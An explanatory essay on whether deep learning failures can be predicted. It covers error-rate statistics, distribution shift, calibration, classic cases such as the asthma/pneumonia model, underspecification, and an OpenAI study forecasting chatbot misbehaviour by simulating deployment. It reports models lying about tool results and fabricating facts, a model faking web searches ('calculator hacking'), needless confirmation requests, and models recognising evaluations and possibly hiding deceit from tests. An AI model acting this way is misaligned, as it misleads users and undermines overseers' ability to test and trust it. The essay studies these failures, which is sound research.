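# Can the failures of deep learning systems be predicted, and do they become less predictable as networks grow?

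## What it means to predict a failure

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, from programs that recognise faces in photographs to chatbots that write essays and computer code. Deep learning systems sometimes fail, meaning that they give an output or take an action that is wrong or unwanted by some stated standard. The dispute over whether anyone can foresee these failures is old for this field. In 2016 the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein wrote in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, published in Nautilus, that nobody knows quite how such systems work, so nobody can predict when they might fail. His claim is hard to judge partly because the word "predict" covers several different tasks.

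### How a deep network gets its behaviour

A deep network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which might be one score for each road sign the photograph could show. "Depth" is the number of layers, and "width" is the number of units in a layer. The network's parameters are its weights and a few other adjustable numbers.

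A training program sets the network's parameters, starting from random values. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the known right answer, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with more examples, up to billions or trillions for the largest models. Engineers don't specify which features the network learns. In a network for images, the first layers tend to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine those into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

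In ordinary software, programmers write the instructions for each feature. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Systems like his company's, in a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah, are "grown more than they are built". Engineers write the training procedure and can read every parameter, but no line of the program states what the network will do with a stop sign in fog. That depends on the parameters, which, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), determine whether a language model answers with gibberish or fluent prose. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the 2010s, has about 60 million parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion according to Kimi's announcement,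 and its model card lists 93 layers.

### Four questions

Predicting failure can mean predicting which inputs a network will get wrong, how often it will fail, what kinds of mistake it will make, or how a future network will fail. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Suppose a network reads road signs for a car. A passenger wants to know whether it will misread the sign ahead. The insurer wants to know how many signs it will misread in a year. An engineer wants to know what kinds of mistake to guard against, such as confusing two speed limits or seeing signs on advertising boards. Recurring kinds of failure like these are called failure modes. Before paying for a larger network that does not yet exist, the manufacturer wants to know how it will fail.

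*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the gap with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. Car A does well on straight roads and badly on winding ones, so a simple formula based only on how winding the road is can forecast its performance quite accurately. Fog affects car B in the same way. Forecasts for C and D require both variables. No simple formula using these variables works for E and F, whose performance may not follow a pattern at all. An insurer would rate all six alike, but a passenger should much prefer A, because they could use it safely by keeping to straight roads.

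It is also possible to predict the kind of failure without knowing which input will cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice among the familiar failures of current systems, and a chatbot released next month will very likely invent facts sometimes. Predicting which questions will lead it to do so is much harder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, attempted this kind of prediction with a general method for estimating how likely several computer vision systems were to fail on a given image. For models that do not exist yet, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a company that forecasts a planned model's average accuracy from its size, data and computing power. Even if accurate, such a forecast may give no indication of a new failure mode.

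### Two hundred errors, but which ones?

If the sign reader has a 2% error rate and reads 10,000 photographs, the expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. If the errors are also independent, meaning that one misreading makes no other more or less likely, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically falls from 200, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = √196 = 14. The count will fall within two standard deviations, between 172 and 228, about 95% of the time. This forecast is precise and requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but it assigns every photograph the same 2% chance of error, so it can't identify which ones will be misread.

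The number of errors is harder to predict when the errors are not independent. If the photographs come in 100 batches of 100 nearly identical frames, and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, the expected count is still 200, but the standard deviation is 140 and there is a 13% chance of no errors at all. The 2% error rate must also be estimated. If it came from a test in which the network misread 20 of 1,000 photographs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, and the expected count from 130 to about 310.

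The forecast can fail when the photographs change, even if the network does not. Perhaps nine in ten of the test pictures were clear, with an error rate of 1%, and one in ten were foggy, with an error rate of 11%, which together make 2%. If the car moves to a coast where half the pictures are foggy, the error rate rises to 6% and the expected number of errors to 600, more than 28 of the old standard deviations above the forecast. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to train or test a system and those it later receives.

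Some shifts can be corrected for in advance. Someone with separate error rates for clear and foggy pictures could have reweighted them for the new mix and predicted the 6% before the move. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its right answer does not. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) develops a similar estimate for a harder case, in which past decisions also determine which outcomes are observed. On intensive-care records, this estimate tracked the true error in the new setting more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

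If the car drives into snow and the test contained no snow, the old results alone cannot give its new failure rate. Collecting thousands of unlabelled photographs of snow does not solve this by itself. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point that unlabelled inputs from the new setting can show ever more precisely what those inputs look like, but cannot reveal which labels go with them if the shift may take any form. For example, two countries might use identical road signs with different meanings. Photographs of the signs would look the same in both, so a network that labelled them correctly for one country would be wrong in the other. A forecast therefore needs an assumption that links the old setting to the new one, and it is only as good as that assumption.

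### Randomness and ignorance

The sign reader's errors looked random until someone sorted them by weather. Much of that apparent randomness was ignorance of a pattern in the failures. Other failures involve real chance. A chatbot usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong a minute later. The obvious way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to repeat the attempt. Statisticians call the part of the error that repeats "bias" and the part that changes "variance".

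*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average penalty that any predictor in a given family can achieve with a limited budget of data and computation. Unpredictability therefore depends on which predictors are considered, and a better predictor can lower it. If the outcome is partly random, though, even the best predictor will incur some average penalty. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability of heads and the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The average of this penalty is the Brier score. Always stating 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is the lowest score anyone can achieve, however well they understand the coin. Always stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and always stating 1 gives 0.30.

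*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) measures how much the outcomes of coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run tests to fix software faults, depend on the task and how much they vary from run to run. It uses public records of two models that each attempted 522 tasks at least four times. Differences in difficulty between tasks accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model on the same task accounted for 42%. Most of the remainder came from particular models suiting particular tasks. The models are old, so the split may not carry over to current agents. The variation between runs limits how well anyone can predict an outcome before a run begins, but it isn't necessarily all chance. A run has many steps, and an observer might see it going wrong halfway through.

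### Ranking failures and stating their probability

A common score for such an observer is the AUC-ROC, which is the chance that the observer rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how AUC-ROC can mislead. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor based only on the task assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one. There are 100 ways to pair a failure with a success. The predictor gives the failure the higher risk in 81 pairs (a failure on the hard task and a success on the easy one),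 the lower risk in one, and the same risk in the 18 pairs that come from a single task. With ties counted as half, its AUC-ROC is 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5. The predictor can help someone choose which task to give the agent, but not decide whether to stop an attempt in progress. In the paper's larger collections of runs, monitors that used the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, while stopping runs early became worthwhile at roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

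When failures are rare, even a predictor that catches most of them can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a predictor for the sign reader catches 80% of the misread photographs and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 10,000 photographs with 200 errors, it raises 160 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct.

The AUC-ROC can also show how much distribution shift degrades performance in practice. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* pooled studies that tested intensive-care models, many of them built to predict death, at hospitals other than those that supplied the original data. The AUC-ROC fell by 0.037 on average, but that average would be a poor guide for any one hospital. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, which is far more variation than chance explains, and about half of the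 cases lost more than 0.05.

The AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the stated risks, so a predictor could halve them all and keep the same score. Calibration concerns whether the numbers themselves can be trusted. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it assigns an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Good ranking and good calibration can each occur without the other. For example, a forecaster that assigns a 2% risk to every one of the sign reader's original photographs is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank any two of them.

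Language models can also predict their own failures by stating how confident they are in their answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. The models were overconfident on hard questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%. On easy tests they were underconfident. The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found when it put 200 questions to 15 models.

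### Telling a forecast from a lucky guess

If fifty people each pick a random photograph and predict that the sign reader will get it wrong, one of them should be right, and may afterwards look like an expert. Forecasters can guard against this by fixing each forecast before the outcome is known, scoring all the forecasts and not just the memorable ones, and comparing the score with that of a simple rule.

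Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ran a test of this kind on ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and stated a probability for each before trying to solve them. After an audit removed 13 unsuitable entries, the probabilities for the remaining 87 averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning 0.5 to every problem. Its ranking of the problems was better than chance, with an AUC-ROC of 0.714, and the 17 it rated most highly included four of the nine it solved. The AUC-ROC is a rough estimate because there were so few successes, several of them on closely related problems, but it suggests that the model's probabilities partly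 distinguished the problems it would solve from those it would not, even though they were far too high overall.

The audit shows why the standard for failure also needs to be specified. In two cases, the written question omitted a condition, and the model exploited the omission to give an answer that was correct for the question as written but useless for the problem the mathematicians had in mind. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both cases from the main count, but a looser rule would have counted them as successes.

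A forecast can look better than it is if the simple rule it is compared with is weak. Shi and Assunção trained predictors to forecast failure from a coding agent's run while it was in progress, and reached an AUC-ROC of about 0.62, modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They then ignored the run and scored each task by the share of 16 other models that had failed it, which gave 0.92. Adding the predictors' output to this difficulty score and the model's identity brought no measurable improvement. The difficulty score can't be used on a task that no other model has tried, but the comparison shows that the predictors had mostly learned which tasks were hard and which models were weak.

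## The case that failures cannot be foreseen without knowing the mechanism

The difficulty score that beat Shi and Assunção's predictors uses no information about how any model works. In a 2016 Nautilus article, Bornstein argued that people cannot foresee a network's failures without knowing its mechanism, meaning the internal computation that turns an input into an output, described in terms a person can follow. He cited Dhruv Batra, then a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, who warned that people who don't know how a system works don't know how it will fail, and that when these systems do fail, "they fail spectacularly disgracefully".

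Bornstein went from ignorance to unpredictability in two sentences. His cases and interviews supply the steps between, and the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training leads a network to use whatever patterns in its data help it produce right answers, including patterns that hold only in that data.
2. A test on similar data cannot show which patterns the network uses, because a pattern peculiar to the data earns as many right answers there as a general one.
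3. In use, the network will meet inputs for which some of its patterns no longer hold, and there it will fail.
4. Foreseeing these failures therefore requires knowing which patterns the network uses.
5. Only knowledge of the network's mechanism can supply that.
6. Nobody has that knowledge for deep networks.

Conclusion: nobody can predict when a deep network will fail.

Much of this is uncontroversial. Batra told Bornstein that machines pick up facts about the dataset rather than the world, and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton gave the example of a network that learns language from formal documents such as Wikipedia and then fails on Twitter. The doubtful claim is that knowing the mechanism is the only way to find out which patterns a network uses. If a well-chosen test can also identify them, the conclusion doesn't follow. Bornstein's three cases are a good place to check whether a test can do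 this.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one set of records, a neural network reached an AUC-ROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted risk factors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers still decided not to use the network on patients.

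A different program in the same project learned rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner (Caruana 2017, *Transparent ML*). If hospitals had relied on a model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

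The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern because the rule learner had, but they did not find the pattern in the network itself. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without asthmatics. They rejected the network because it might have learned similar patterns that they didn't know about. If pregnant women had also received aggressive care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct that model by changing one weight.

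In the best-known example used to argue that foreseeing failures requires knowing the mechanism, people predicted a dangerous kind of failure in a network they could not interpret, using what they knew about the data and about hospitals.

A test on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatics there did die less often. A trial that withheld intensive care from them would have exposed it, but would have been indefensible. Someone could have tested for it easily by giving the network the same patient record twice, once with asthma marked and once without, and comparing the two risks. One of the project's datasets had only 46 features per patient, few enough to repeat the check for every feature and show the results to a doctor.

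Later work on these data is better evidence for Bornstein's side, because a readable model exposed problems that no one had suspected. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a transparent model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus a few from pairs of features, and a doctor can inspect each contribution as a graph. Its AUC-ROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data. The asthma pattern turned up again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract on the same work, reports that the old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had known to worry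 about them. Checking all 46 features of the old network one by one would probably have exposed these problems too, but a photograph has no such short list of meaningful features to check.

### Drapes and beds

Batra's group studied a network that answers questions about photographs. It takes in one small patch of the picture at a time until it has enough to answer, so researchers can record its path as they would track a person's eyes. Bornstein reported in Nautilus that it answered about as accurately as the best humans. But when asked whether a window had drapes, it began at the bottom of the picture rather than going to a window, and stopped if it reached a bed. In the training photographs, windows with drapes were often in bedrooms.

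This is knowledge of the mechanism only in a limited sense. Batra's group recorded something closer to behaviour, which this particular design happens to expose, and Batra told Bornstein that he had left the search for patterns in the network's internal structure to others. Photographs of bedrooms with bare windows and living rooms with drapes could have revealed the same thing. If the network answered yes for the bedrooms and no for the living rooms, it was relying on the bed. An ordinary test set may contain few of either, and there would be little reason to collect them without already suspecting beds. The recorded path gave a reason to suspect them, but the photographs would still be needed for confirmation, because people can easily read too much into this kind of evidence. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University warned in the same article that a complex model's output allows many explanations,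 from which people may pick the one they want.

In an older case, testing revealed the fault only after the system had failed. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to steer a Humvee by imitating his own driving. It did well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, forcing Pomerleau to grab the wheel. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), he found the cause only by testing the network's responses to many different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, a method that failed at the bridge. Testing it on a few pictures of bridges would have exposed the fault before the drive, but nobody had thought to include them.

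### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

The third case is an electronic circuit rather than a neural network. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies, mixes and randomly alters the better designs in a set, to configure 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock, and each cell passed on a signal within a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time either tone in any obvious way. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best design appeared to work perfectly.

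In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson found that only 32 of the circuit's cells mattered. A few of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held them at a fixed value. He suggested that they acted through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

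According to Bornstein, the circuit failed completely when Thompson copied it to another batch of components or changed the temperature. Thompson's 1997 paper reports much milder failures. When he moved the design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different design from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output jumped to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time.

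Thompson could predict this kind of failure without fully understanding the circuit. The circuit had no clock, so it could keep time only through the physical properties of its components, which change with temperature and differ between chips. Knowing this general physics was enough for him to decide what to test. He never learned how the unconnected cells contributed, but he could still measure the conditions under which the circuit failed. His proposed fix also relied on better testing. He suggested scoring every candidate on about ten chips, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages.

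### Equal scores, different networks

People could test for each of these failures once they had a reason to. A later version of the argument is harder to answer because it concerns networks that the same training procedure produces with the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. Researchers then cannot tell from the score which of those networks they have.

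They introduce the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D the number of days they remain infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.4 with D = 5 fits the data, and so does β = 0.25 with D = 20. If nothing checks the epidemic, the share of the population infected at its peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. The first pair of values gives R = 2 and a peak of 15%, while the second gives R = 5 and a peak of 48%. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

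D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep learning by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. A larger network, first trained on about 300 million other images, was more accurate throughout but still underspecified. The standard deviation across its copies was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on photographs with reduced contrast.

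The copies can also differ in the cues they use. The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how strongly each version linked occupations to men or women, and found that the correlation with the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some versions therefore relied on gender associations much more than others, even though their scores were nearly the same.

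D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from the asthma case. There, the misleading pattern improved accuracy on the hospital records, so any accurate model was likely to learn it, and a failure in one model was evidence about others. When a procedure is underspecified, the cue a network uses depends on chance because the data don't determine it. For example, the researchers took two models that predict kidney injury and differ only in their random seed, then shifted the recorded time of day in the patients' data and removed some blood tests. Both models changed some of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. Knowing the data and the training method was enough to predict the asthma failure, but predicting these failures also requires facts about the individual network.

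However, those facts need not concern its mechanism. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular requirement, and they found all these differences with such tests, without tracing any network's computation. We can even use their 50 copies to forecast the accuracy of a fifty-first on the pixelated photographs, which would probably be within two standard deviations of the average, between about 15% and 25%. Stress tests are limited because somebody has to choose them. In the language experiments, a network's result on one stress test was usually little help in predicting its result on another, so passing several gives limited assurance about a requirement that nobody tested.

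### Systems without separate parts

Software engineers have long dealt with the problem of choosing tests by building a system from parts and checking each part. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, argues that this is impossible with neural networks. He spent 20 years working on formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to show that software meets an exact specification. These methods depend on working out what a whole system does from what its parts do and how they fit together. In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Boiten writes that a neural network has no internal structure that relates meaningfully to its function, so engineers can test only the whole network.

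Boiten doubts that testing a system as a whole can achieve much. There are far too many possible inputs to try, and if the outputs are partly random, one correct answer doesn't show that the system will usually answer correctly. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, but this measure is meaningless for a neural network because every computation uses the whole network. Retraining the network to remove one error may also introduce others anywhere. Boiten concludes that professionals should keep such systems out of serious applications, except in limited roles where something else can catch their errors or where people expect only probabilities, as in weather forecasting.

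These points count much less against estimates of a failure rate, which don't require trying every input. A test on 1,000 photographs gave a usable range for the sign reader's error rate, however many photographs are possible. Asking a chatbot the same question many times also shows how often it answers that question correctly. Boiten's objection is much stronger against anyone who wants assurance that no untested input will cause a dangerous failure.

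He also overstates the lack of structure. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes how researchers traced a language model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. The feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. But this knowledge was very incomplete. Amodei's company had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

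Amodei makes a narrower version of the 2016 argument, about harmful actions that a system's developers did not intend. Because developers don't understand the mechanisms, he writes, they "cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors" and struggle to rule them out. He adds a reason that was missing in 2016, which is that conversing with a model is an unreliable test for deceit, rather like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The tests proposed above for the pneumonia and drapes networks work only if a network treats an input the same way whether or not it is part of a test. A model that can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, may not do so, and then even a well-chosen test could mislead. Experiments are needed to find out whether looking inside a model would work better.

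### Forecasting without understanding

Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, had questioned the demand for understanding before Bornstein's article appeared. In KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), he argued that researchers with enormous datasets could instead "place faith in empirical success". He thought one purpose of machine learning is to build models that use more features than any person could track, and that insisting on readable models might defeat that purpose. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) adds that many of the best-performing methods have no theoretical guarantees.

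A year later, Lipton (2016) made the reply more carefully in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He argued that if trusting a model means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretation adds nothing. He also doubted that the usual alternatives are as readable as people assume. A linear model with a great many inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network, and its weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the inputs also record old age.

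Failures can sometimes be predicted without knowing the mechanism, so the general principle behind the 2016 argument is false. Insurers priced life policies from records of deaths long before doctors understood most diseases. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, made a similar point to Scientific American, saying that people trust their brains all the time with no idea how they work. Forecasts like these rest on a long record of similar cases and some reason to expect that the next case will resemble them. Records of past deaths are therefore a poor guide to a new epidemic, as is long experience of human mistakes to the failures of networks, which can classify a pattern of black and yellow stripes as a school bus.

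Lipton accepts this limit and uses the asthma case to illustrate it. If hospitals used the model to allocate care, asthmatics would get less, and the model's good record would no longer apply. He thinks people ask for interpretability when the test doesn't measure what they want from a model in use. He and Bornstein agree that a good score may not hold under new conditions. The remaining dispute is whether knowing the mechanism is the only remedy.

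Knowing the mechanism may not be enough to predict failures either. The American credit-scoring company FICO has used logistic regression partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which makes them no more likely to repay. A lender who knows the formula can foresee this kind of failure but cannot tell from the formula how many borrowers will raise their scores this way.

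### What the argument still threatens

The argument is weaker against forecasts of how often a network will fail than against the other three senses of prediction. Developers can estimate the failure rate from a random sample of inputs while conditions stay the same, and from a new sample when conditions change. They can also try to imitate the new conditions before release.

Predicting which inputs a network will get wrong doesn't generally require knowing the mechanism either, because other models' failures can predict them well. Underspecification is a reason to expect this method to work less well on unfamiliar inputs. The two kidney models were nearly identical, but neither would have been much help in predicting the patients for whom the other changed its decision.

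Some predictions do not require knowing the mechanism. A developer can estimate a network's average accuracy from its planned size and data before training, when there is no mechanism to study. Predicting which cues the network will use is much harder, because changing only the random seed can change them.

Not knowing a network's mechanism is a serious obstacle to predicting what kinds of failure it will have. A stress test can confirm that a network relies on beds, roadside grass or asthma, but somebody must suspect it first. That suspicion came from a readable model in the pneumonia project, from basic physics in Thompson's laboratory and from a near-crash in Pomerleau's Humvee. Knowing the network's mechanism is another source of such suspicions, and it matters most where the others are weakest, as when a network has too many inputs to check one by one or a model behaves well only when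 someone is testing it.

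## The case for predicting failures by testing

Defenders of testing reply that nobody needs to suspect a failure in advance if the test inputs are a fair sample of the inputs the network will receive in use. The failure rate in the sample then estimates the failure rate in use, with a margin of error like the road-sign reader's. The estimate holds whether the network relies on beds, roadside grass or something nobody has thought of.

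This reasoning is sound, but the hard part is making the test fair. A fair test of a chatbot has to use prompts that resemble what millions of people will type into it next month, and most safety tests are not designed to do that.

### What hand-made tests lack

Developers usually test a new model on prompts written for the purpose or chosen because they had caused trouble before. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes three weaknesses of such tests for predicting everyday behaviour.

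The prompts may not cover the situation that triggers a failure. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, had a new habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. OpenAI was not tracking it at the time.

The prompts are also unrepresentative. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A later model, GPT-5.4, gave an unacceptable reply to 21% of those that test for harassment. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate was about 63 in 100,000, more than 300 times lower. OpenAI makes these prompts hard on purpose to see whether known weaknesses have improved, so the results don't show how often the model fails in everyday use.

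Finally, models can often recognise a test. The researchers gave transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as evaluations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues propose taking the test inputs from real use instead. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

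1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any important ones to the list of kinds to track.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply shows a given kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
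5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

For example, researchers can test the new model on a student's conversation with the old one about a chemistry problem. They keep the student's question and the earlier exchanges, and the new model writes its own answer. This can trigger a failure that nobody had imagined. Whether the researchers find it depends on how many conversations they replay and how well they search the replies.

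Fixing the graders in advance stops anyone from adjusting the standard to suit the forecast, but it also means the comparison can miss the graders' own errors. If a grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the predicted and measured rates will both be too low, and the forecast can still look accurate.

The study covers the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that write out their reasoning before they answer. It draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about what a tool had returned.

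The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. The model was already in use by then, so the new forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release it, but they were still blind because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

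### Predicting the direction of change

Nine of the 20 categories also have Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

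Much of the gap comes from one category, extremism. None of the four models gave an unacceptable reply to the Challenging Prompts for extremism, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. This accounts for three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is smaller, with nine of ten cases right against seven for the Challenging Prompts. The extremism misses still reflect a weakness in the Challenging Prompts, though, because a test that every model passes is a poor way to predict change.

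Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, measured on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios rather than differences. However, anyone who knew roughly which kinds of misbehaviour were common would get a high correlation, because the common kinds were more than 100 times as frequent as the rare ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecaster who repeats the rates of GPT-5.2.

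### The same rate as last time

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this simple forecast. They scored each forecast by how unlikely the real counts were under it. If the forecast rate is p and the graders flag K of N replies, the penalty is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N. A lower penalty is better, and mistakes about common misbehaviour usually raise it more than mistakes about rare misbehaviour.

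The simulation had a lower penalty than the simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if chance alone decided which forecast did better in each category, the simulation would do at least this well 66% of the time. An earlier version of the analysis gave a p-value of 0.20, partly because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That error made the simple forecast look worse than it was.

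Five of the categories show how mixed the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

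The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast came within 5% of the new rate. This success almost exactly cancelled the loss on fabricated facts in the score. The largest error was on calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. A developer who believed the forecast would have concluded that calculator hacking had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common.

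OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Repeating the old rates for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5, because many rates barely changed between the two models.

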